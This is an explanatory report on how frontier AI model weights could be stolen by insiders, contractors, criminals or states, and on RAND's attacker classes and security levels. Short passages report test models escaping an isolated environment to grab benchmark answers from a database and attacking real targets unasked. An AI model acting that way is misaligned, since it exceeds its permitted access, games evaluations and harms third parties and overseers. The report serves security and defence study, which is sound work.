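# Theft of dangerous AI checkpoints, and how to secure model weights against insiders, contractors, criminal groups and states

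## What a dangerous checkpoint is and what a thief would gain

Model weight theft means copying an AI model's core files without any right to them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well and answers people roughly as its developer wants. The finished weights determine what the model does, and whoever has them can run it. Most developers of the strongest models therefore keep the weights on machines they control and sell access through an interface. Customers send text to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back an answer.

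A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, made during or after training. A dangerous checkpoint is one that could help a hostile party cause serious harm, because of its abilities, its missing safeguards or both. Many checkpoints pose no particular danger. Possible thieves range from a single employee to the intelligence service of a large state. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concentrated on weights rather than other secrets because a thief who copies them doesn't need the training data, algorithms and large amount of computing power required to reproduce them. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently.

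### Checkpoints and other model artefacts

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Some chips fail along the way, so developers save checkpoints regularly and restart from the last good one. They also keep checkpoints for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a version without safeguards against harmful answers. Outside evaluators also test versions with and without safeguard training. A single product can therefore exist in several versions, some far more permissive than the one on sale.

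A model artefact is any file from which someone could rebuild a model or part of it: a checkpoint, a compressed copy, a set of add-on weights, a backup. Sizes differ a great deal. Take an illustrative model of one trillion parameters, a parameter being one number in the list. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about that scale; Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, which gives

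1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger, because it includes extra data for every parameter. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares, at four bytes each. The checkpoint also holds a more precise four-byte copy of the parameter itself. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a trillion parameters, and 14 TB if the developer also saves the two-byte working copy. The extra 10 or 12 TB is useful to a thief who wants to continue training where the developer left off, but not to one who only wants to run the model.

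| Artefact | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights with training state | 12 to 14 | 12 to 14 TB |
| Compressed copy, one byte per weight | 1 | 1 TB |
| Compressed copy, half a byte per weight | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| LoRA adapter (worked example below) | about 0.006 | about 6 GB |

Compression here means rounding each weight to a coarser value, which reduces quality somewhat. Add-on weights are a small correction to an existing model. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a developer freezes the original model and trains only the correction. Suppose one block of the model is a grid W of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, 100 million in all. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin grids, B of 10,000 by 16 and A of 16 by 10,000, so that the adapted block is W + BA. The correction takes 320,000 numbers, about 0.3 per cent of the original.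 At the same ratio throughout, the adapter for a trillion-parameter model would fill about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick. The adapter does nothing without the base model, but for someone who has already stolen that model or obtained a published copy, the adapter may be the only part that is still secret.

A backup is as large and as useful as whatever it copies, so a thief who takes a forgotten backup gets the same data as one who breaks into the main store.

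Secrets much smaller than these files provide most of their protection from outsiders. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who or what is asking for access. An encryption key is a secret value needed to read an encrypted file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. Developers can use hashes to confirm that two copies are identical without comparing terabytes of data, but a compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the original and is nearly as dangerous.

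### What makes a checkpoint dangerous

A developer can build safeguards into the weights or around them. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model tends to decline harmful requests. The other safeguards run on the developer's servers and include classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous topics), account checks, usage logs and bans. A thief who copies the weights gets the refusal training but none of these other safeguards.

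Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, are one model with one set of weights. Anyone can use Fable 5, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, at first those who defend critical software. Fable 5 comes with classifiers that watch for work on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. When a classifier fires in the web or phone app, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers catch the requests. The public and restricted products differ only in this added software, which a thief would have no reason to take, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos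 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those models.

The harm that the unguarded abilities could do is less certain. In one of Anthropic's exercises, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan the defence of a rice crop against an engineered fungus. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. Six teams is a small sample, the graders were guessing at the time saved, and the task was a benign stand-in for weapons work. In a separate trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, none of five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of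 the company's threshold for novel weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies had similar doubts in 2025 and added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Safeguards are most often missing from checkpoints that are never released to the public. A helpful-only version is a model that follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones. Developers make such versions because refusals make it hard to see what a model can do. Anthropic's biologists and chemists used one for much of their testing, though even that version considered refusing on a small fraction of tasks. A helpful-only version is the most convenient one for a thief to find because the refusals have already been removed. Transformer's *Internal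 AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (July 2026) names staff with access to such models as one of the biggest worries about AI inside companies.

Unreleased models may be stronger than anything on the market. Anthropic had one in the summer of 2026 that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plan to release it. It described the model as one of many exploratory versions that Anthropic routinely trains and tests in its research. An exploratory version has no customers, so the developer has less reason to finish the safeguards that a public release would require.

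Developers also run some models with the safeguards off in order to test them. In July 2026 OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a stronger pre-release model on a set of cyber tasks. According to Transformer, the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into a database containing the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access. An independent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that ten runs led to action against real targets, and that 17 of the 19 separate actions came from Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards. Nobody had asked the models to carry out these attacks, but a thief who held the weights could.

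Researchers also deliberately train some models to misbehave, for example by hiding a goal from the people questioning them, to test whether their methods detect it. Many of these models are small or weak, and stealing one would add little to what a criminal can already do. The risk grows with the strength of the base model. A model trained to misbehave could also end up in someone's product, by mistake or deliberately, because its file looks like an ordinary checkpoint.

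### What possession adds to access

The developer of a closed model can change the terms of use or cut off access at any time, but it has no such control over a copy of the weights on someone else's disk. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a credential that gave them access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. They had access for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

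The best evidence on what the developer loses comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists monitoring, classifiers and bans among the measures that depend on control over access, and describes their loss after release as permanent. The model keeps its refusal training, but someone with the weights can often reverse it easily by further training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals with a few repeated attempts and no further training. Recalling the weights doesn't work either, because a hosting site can take them down but users who have already downloaded them can pass them on by other means, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

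Monitoring is probably the largest of these losses, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes several attacks on the company's customers that Anthropic caught only by looking at many requests over time. A developer can't monitor a stolen model this way. The thief can also train the model further on private data for a particular purpose, or run it continuously without a usage limit. In one respect, theft is worse for the developer than publishing the weights, because everyone knows when weights are published and can prepare, whereas a thief has good reason to keep the theft secret.

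### What the thief still needs

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. Keeping the architecture secret is a poor last line of defence, because it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

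Hardware is the more serious obstacle. The weights have to sit in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so 2 TB of weights needs 15 of them, not counting the memory needed to process text. A copy compressed to half a byte per weight fits on four, with a little room to spare. Few individuals own such machines, but many companies rent them out. As a rough guide to running costs, AISI put the cost of one very long simulated cyberattack, of 100 million tokens (word fragments), at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, all at advertised prices. A thief with a handful of users would use each chip less efficiently than a company that serves thousands, and so would pay more per token. Running the model would still cost far less than training it. The training estimates that RAND cites for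 models of 2023 run from $78 million to nearly $200 million.

Software to run the model is easier to get, because people who run open models have published good versions, though it would need adapting for a model with an unusual design. It is harder to judge how much the thief's skill would matter. In the chemistry tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 performed in proportion to its user's expertise, and the plans ran into problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve. A stolen model would presumably be worth most to groups that already have specialists, laboratories or hackers.

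### The objection from open-weight models

A sceptic could argue that stealing a leading closed model isn't worth committing a difficult and serious crime, because an open model of similar ability will be free to download within months. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 from the previous August. GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2, and the margins of error overlap.

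Cyber tests partly support the objection. AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, whereas open models in 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Open models can also already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who needs only that capability can use an open model and doesn't have to steal a closed one.

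But the four-month lag is an average over general tests, and a thief of a dangerous checkpoint wants the specific abilities that the developer withholds. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that on cyber GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. The lag may even be growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the four months slightly wider than the gap in October 2025, and by October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, warns that such indices give an incomplete picture, because they test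 models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. None of these measurements covers biology. Outsiders also can't test a model that its developer keeps to itself, so a thief who took something like Model 2 would be further ahead of the public than any published lag.

A few months also matter a good deal. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Theft would give an attacker those abilities while the repairs were still under way. The Firefox result depends on the delay between when a fix is published and when it reaches people's computers, which is much shorter than four months.

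The objection therefore holds for some thieves and some files. A fraudster who wants a competent assistant that won't refuse can download one, and once an open model matches an old checkpoint in the relevant abilities, guarding the old one achieves little. But the objection is weak for a state that wants the best available help with cyberattacks or pathogens now. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a determined, sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were making this a priority. The incentive to steal may still be rising. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, theft becomes relatively more attractive as developers close off other ways of using a strong model without safeguards, by checking customers more strictly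 and making distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) harder.

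## Who might take one, and how defences are rated against them

People who might steal a checkpoint differ in motive, budget and existing access to the file. An intelligence service with millions of dollars to spend still has to find a way in, while a researcher at the company may have no money for a theft but may open the weights as part of their ordinary work.

### Employees and contractors

Insiders misuse access that a developer or its partner gave them. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND studied the theft of weights, named bribery, extortion and ideology as motives in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. RAND also includes disgruntled employees, who may want to hurt the company. An employee who acts alone needs very little money to copy the weights. A lone thief would probably sell the weights, publish them or pass them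 to whoever had asked for them, rather than run the model.

Nevo used some simple arithmetic to show how quickly the risk grows with the number of people who can read the weights. Suppose a chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees. The chance that all 50 are honest is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36,

which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them leaks the weights. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be even that sure. The 98 per cent is an assumption, though, and the answer depends heavily on it: at 99.9 per cent the chance of a leak falls to about 5 per cent. The calculation also treats the employees as independent of one another, which colleagues with a shared grievance are not. Cutting the number of readers helps whatever the true figure is. With ten people at 98 per cent, the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent.

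Contractors include the firms that label data, host servers and maintain buildings. Their staff can have the same motives as the developer's own employees, and the developer usually knows less about them because another firm hires them. RAND points out that even a cleaner or repairer who can enter a room with a sensitive device may be enough for an attack, and cites thieves who posed as night cleaners to plant keystroke recorders in a London bank. Many contractors have no access to the weights. The data-labelling contractors of April 2026 could only use Anthropic's models, which is much less than having a copy of the weights.

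### Criminal groups and rival companies

Most criminal groups want money. RAND's benchmark for a strong one is ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. Such a group could demand a ransom for a stolen checkpoint, sell copies or use the model for its own fraud and hacking. A ransom demand would at least alert the developer to the theft. Many criminals would settle for a free open model instead.

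RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same class as these gangs. Terrorists would want the weights for the harm the model could help them do, and this kind of misuse worries Nevo most. He told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it hardly matters that the company has a better one a few months later.

A rival AI company already has the chips and engineers to make full use of a stolen checkpoint. It could study the weights, train them further or use the model to produce training data. Selling the result openly would be risky, since the original developer might recognise its own model. Distillation would be easier than theft, since it needs only the other model's answers. RAND puts industrial espionage organisations in the same class as criminal gangs, but a company backed by a government could draw on far more resources.

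### States, and states that recruit employees

A state might want a checkpoint for espionage, for weapons research or to help its own industry catch up. Nevo thought a theft could put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. States also have the specialists to use a strong model and can pay for the hardware to run many copies.

Public figures on what states spend on hacking are incomplete. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in the US Defense Department's 2020 budget, with another $2.6 billion for training. It puts North Korea's alleged spending at $400 million to $800 million, based on a 2015 BBC News article about a defector's warnings. For China, it cites an FBI director's remark that implied a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers. None of these figures is specific to stealing AI models, but a state can use the tools and staff it already has against a developer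 at little extra cost. For this reason, RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the market price of breaking into it.

States have another advantage in finding zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government. According to Nevo, the government passes the reports to its hacking units, and the rules punish people who tell almost anyone else. A capable state can also get a steady supply of new flaws by breaking into the channels researchers everywhere use to report them to software makers.

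A state can combine these resources with an employee's access. It can pay or threaten someone who already works at the developer, or send a loyal candidate to apply for a job. Firewalls and passwords do little to stop this, because the employee has a legitimate account and a reason to be near the weights. The state supplies the money, technical help and protection that a disgruntled researcher would lack.

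Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that acts in secret. A developer would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government were willing to use legal and physical power against domestic companies.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024 to give developers and governments a common vocabulary for these threats. The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them.

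| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
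| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, including hackers, spies and experts in physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

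The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A low-priority operation by a capable gang counts as OC2. The top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to them.

Insiders fit RAND's scale badly because a single employee has far less money and hacking skill than a ten-person gang but much better access. RAND put both in OC3 because strong protection against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

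### The 38 attack vectors and their scores

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. It looked for a documented success of each method against a real system. Where it found none, it kept the method if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public. Each of the nine categories below has one example, with RAND's scores for the five classes of attacker.

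| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into helping | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a flaw in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
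| Methods specific to AI | 5 | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | A supplier that holds sensitive information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

"Securing AI Model Weights" draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts gave estimates, commented on revised versions and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers.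 The researchers therefore used a "center of mass" of opinion, which is looser than an average. They overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, a 3 means 40 to 60, a 4 means 60 to 80, and a 5 means more than 80. Each score applies to one operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. If a method is meant to beat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the company had that defence.

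Bribery, for example, scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five types of attacker. An amateur or a lone professional has at most a 20 per cent chance of buying useful help from an employee. A crime syndicate or an ordinary state operation has a 60 to 80 per cent chance, and a top-priority state operation more than 80 per cent. The estimates account for whether the attacker would risk offering a bribe as well as whether it would work. A bribe counts as successful if it directly advances the theft, for instance by getting the thief a credential, but the thief may still have to decrypt the file and move it out. If a theft needed three independent steps, each with a 60 to 80 per cent chance, the whole plan would succeed 22 to 51 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances, since the developer has to withstand all of them.

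RAND also used the scores to assign defences to security levels, placing measures against each method at the lowest level where the matching class of attacker scores above 1. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Planting a candidate for a job scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 across OC1 to OC5, so defences against it start at SL4.

If a method counts as open to attackers when it scores above 1, OC1 attackers have 10 of the 38 methods open to them, OC2 15, OC3 29, OC4 37 and OC5 all 38. The largest increase is at OC3, which covers organised crime and insiders and ranks below the state attackers. Only the military takeover of a facility scores 1 for OC4. RAND writes that eight methods are infeasible for the first three classes and feasible for stronger attackers, but its own scores give nine.

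### Five levels of defence

*Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level lists the estimated minimum measures needed to defend against the attacker class of the same number. A developer at one level also needs the measures from every level below it.

SL1 is ordinary good security practice. Staff have access only to what they need and log in with a password and a second proof of identity. The developer updates its software reasonably often, encrypts the weights as best it can and records who uses sensitive files. RAND considers this enough to stop little more than trivial attacks.

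At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. It encrypts them whenever they move between machines, stores the keys in a dedicated system and tracks copies across its network. Guards protect the data centres, and outsiders test the defences. An SL2 system should stop most professional opportunists. RAND does not include insiders among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached this level.

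SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. The developer stores the weights centrally on dedicated machines, and staff work with them through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. More than one person must approve any sensitive action. An insider-threat programme watches for warning signs, automated tools look for unusual activity, and a well-funded outside team tries to break in, sometimes playing the part of a dishonest employee. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security, because it assumes an attacker will have some access or ability that nobody foresaw.

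Moving to SL4 requires hardware changes, because RAND no longer trusts software alone at the critical points. Physical devices cap how much data can leave the weight store. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs, and hardware protects the monitoring logs from alteration. Staff can't bring unauthorised devices near the machines and may face occasional integrity tests. The developer also vets its investors, since an attacker could use an investor's influence over the company. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

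At SL5, all weights except the copies that serve users sit on a network with no outside connection, and nobody approaches them unsupervised. Lost encryption keys cannot be recovered, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. Hardware and software come from the developer or an extremely reliable source, and the number of layers rises to eight. RAND defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

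In 2024 RAND thought that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information through in only one direction. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and software that operators can't freely change. Builders can test the design, but it is not evidence that a working facility would withstand an OC5 attack.

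### Limits of the ratings

Every score is a judgement, and the experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about spying, physical attacks and what the strongest states can do. They agreed mainly that they were uncertain about the AI-specific methods. They disagreed more about the defences at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because opinions varied so widely, the upper two levels are probably best treated as informed proposals.

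The scores may be too low for states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate based on public cases would miss them. RAND also assumed that states have methods nobody else has discovered.

The rule for placing defences treats a score of 1 as infeasible, but a score of 1 can mean a chance of success as high as 20 per cent. Ten independent attempts with a 15 per cent chance each would produce at least one success about 80 per cent of the time. This matters more at the lower levels, where there are many attackers.

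The levels are also benchmarks, and meeting one doesn't guarantee that the weights are secure. A developer could implement nearly every SL4 measure and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten backup. RAND stresses that extra spending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. It says the lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expected to correct them over time.

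RAND's classes measure an attacker's strength in people and months, which is probably their most outdated feature. In 2024 AI systems could do little of an attacker's work. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced in 2026 cost roughly $1,000 each, the entire budget of an OC1 operation. RAND had given amateurs only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of exploiting flaws that were known but not fully fixed. An amateur might still lack the skill to direct such a model, but the price of the labour has clearly fallen. RAND did not include finding new software flaws among the seven methods it marked as likely to change very quickly if they changed at all. Those seven were deceiving staff, cracking passwords and the five methods specific to AI.

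### Theft of research knowledge

A developer whose checkpoints are secure can still lose its lead if someone steals the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to these methods. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a more efficient training procedure. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months because of such progress.

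Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve many later models. But applying an insight takes computing power, data and engineers, so insights are especially attractive to a rival company or a state with its own AI industry, and less so to a criminal group, which might still sell them. The two kinds of theft overlap, because a checkpoint can reveal some of the methods used to make it.

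Insights are much harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep terabytes of weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and put them into code. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain over the phone. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network, would slow the theft of a checkpoint but would hardly affect someone who remembers an idea and leaves for another job.

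Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include risks from former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside or outside the building, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights. The team consulted 20 experts, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts ranked human intelligence as the top threat. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed credentials and careless former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

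The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the corresponding levels for weights. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption, so that even a spy planted on the staff by a state should reach only one area of research. At ISL5, people with access to one of the most sensitive compartments may not enter another. Staff may also face travel restrictions and live on site.

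Those rules would make research slower, since many advances come from combining ideas across teams. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and very costly, but disagreed about when it was worth it. People with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted their value. A developer can choose different levels for different assets. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought the weights were the more likely target.

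## Employees and contractors who misuse their access

Most defences against outsiders check a person's identity and permissions. An insider legitimately passes both checks. The firewall admits an employee's laptop because the company issued it, and encrypted storage opens the file because the employee is allowed to read it. Software that scans for hostile code finds none. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells tools against insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust whatever that person does next. He said this can miss threats that develop over time, according to Mint's October 2026 version of the article.

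An insider knows where the files are and which requests look normal, and can collect the files a little at a time over months. Rules such as two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve sensitive actions, limit what an insider can do alone. Without such rules, the developer has to notice that someone is using their access for something other than their job.

### From recruitment to discovery

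A typical case starts with a bribe, a grievance or a plan to start a business. Most of this happens outside the company's systems, so the people best placed to notice are colleagues, managers and the employee who is approached. OpenAI prepares its staff for such approaches with invented scenarios, including one where a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. Other training covers offers of money, eavesdropping in cafes and seduction. Managers can notice a grievance more easily than a secret payment, but most people with a grievance never steal anything.

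States recruit employees of technology companies. A US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter, of acting as an agent of a foreign government and acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about critics of Saudi Arabia for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He received 42 months in prison.

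Collection comes next, and it leaves better traces because it usually happens on the developer's own machines, where logs can record which files someone opened and how many. Weights are easier to watch than documents at this stage. A researcher may open hundreds of documents in a normal month, but people rarely open a checkpoint by hand, since a program loads it, so a personal account that copies one to an unusual place should stand out.

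The insider then has to move the material somewhere the owner doesn't control, such as a personal cloud account, a USB stick or a phone. Terabytes of weights are conspicuous on a network, unlike a few hundred pages of documents. The owner may learn of the theft from an alarm, a colleague, an outside tip or the thief's own publicity. The later the owner finds out, the less they can do, because other people may already have copies.

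The best-known cases differ in what the person obtained.

| Case | Who had access | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | A software engineer | Documents on chips and data-centre software |
| xAI's lawsuit | An engineer who left for OpenAI | Confidential files, according to xAI |
| OpenAI listening device, 2026 | An engineer | No recording that investigators have reported finding |
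| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractors at outside firms | Use of the model for about two weeks |
| LLaMA, 2023 | People whom Meta had approved | Weights |
| Mistral model, 2024 | An employee of a customer | Weights, in compressed form |

None of the six cases involves an employee copying weights from a leading developer's own servers. This is mildly reassuring, but a careful thief would try to keep the theft from becoming public.

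### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the infrastructure of its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

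A former Google engineer took documents detailing Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. None of the listed material is a model's weights. A thief could use it to build better machines for training and running models, but would still need a model to run on them.

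Counts of the material vary. At the trial, prosecutors cited more than 500 files and more than 2,000 pages, while the revised indictment of 2025 alleged over 1,000 files. The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged the theft of 105 trade secrets in over 1,200 documents, totaling more than 14,000 pages. The larger figures probably cover everything prosecutors said he uploaded, and the smaller ones only the part they proved in court.

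Ding's other activities gave Google several chances to notice that something was wrong. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu. Late that year he travelled to China and began joining its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors say he told Google about neither company. While he was in China, an intern used his Google identity card several times, which prosecutors said was meant to make it look as if he was in the office. Because badge records show only that a card was used, Google would have needed a reason to compare them with camera footage or with where Ding was logging in from, which could have exposed the deception.

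According to Mugglehead, a small news site, Google learned in the days after Ding resigned that he had appeared at a Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive, and FBI agents searched his home in January. If that account is right, Google discovered the theft about 19 months after the first upload. The uploads had stopped almost eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last few weeks on Google's network would have missed them. Ding may also have avoided notice because he used a cloud service that Google sells, and an employee's traffic to it presumably attracts less attention than traffic to an unfamiliar server.

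### Trade secrets and espionage

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. A trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. To prove theft under US law, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that this would harm the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. Each count of theft carries up to 10 years in prison and each count of espionage up to 15.

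Ding's lawyers contested both. They argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors wanted to turn Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that the defence lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury in his closing speech that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

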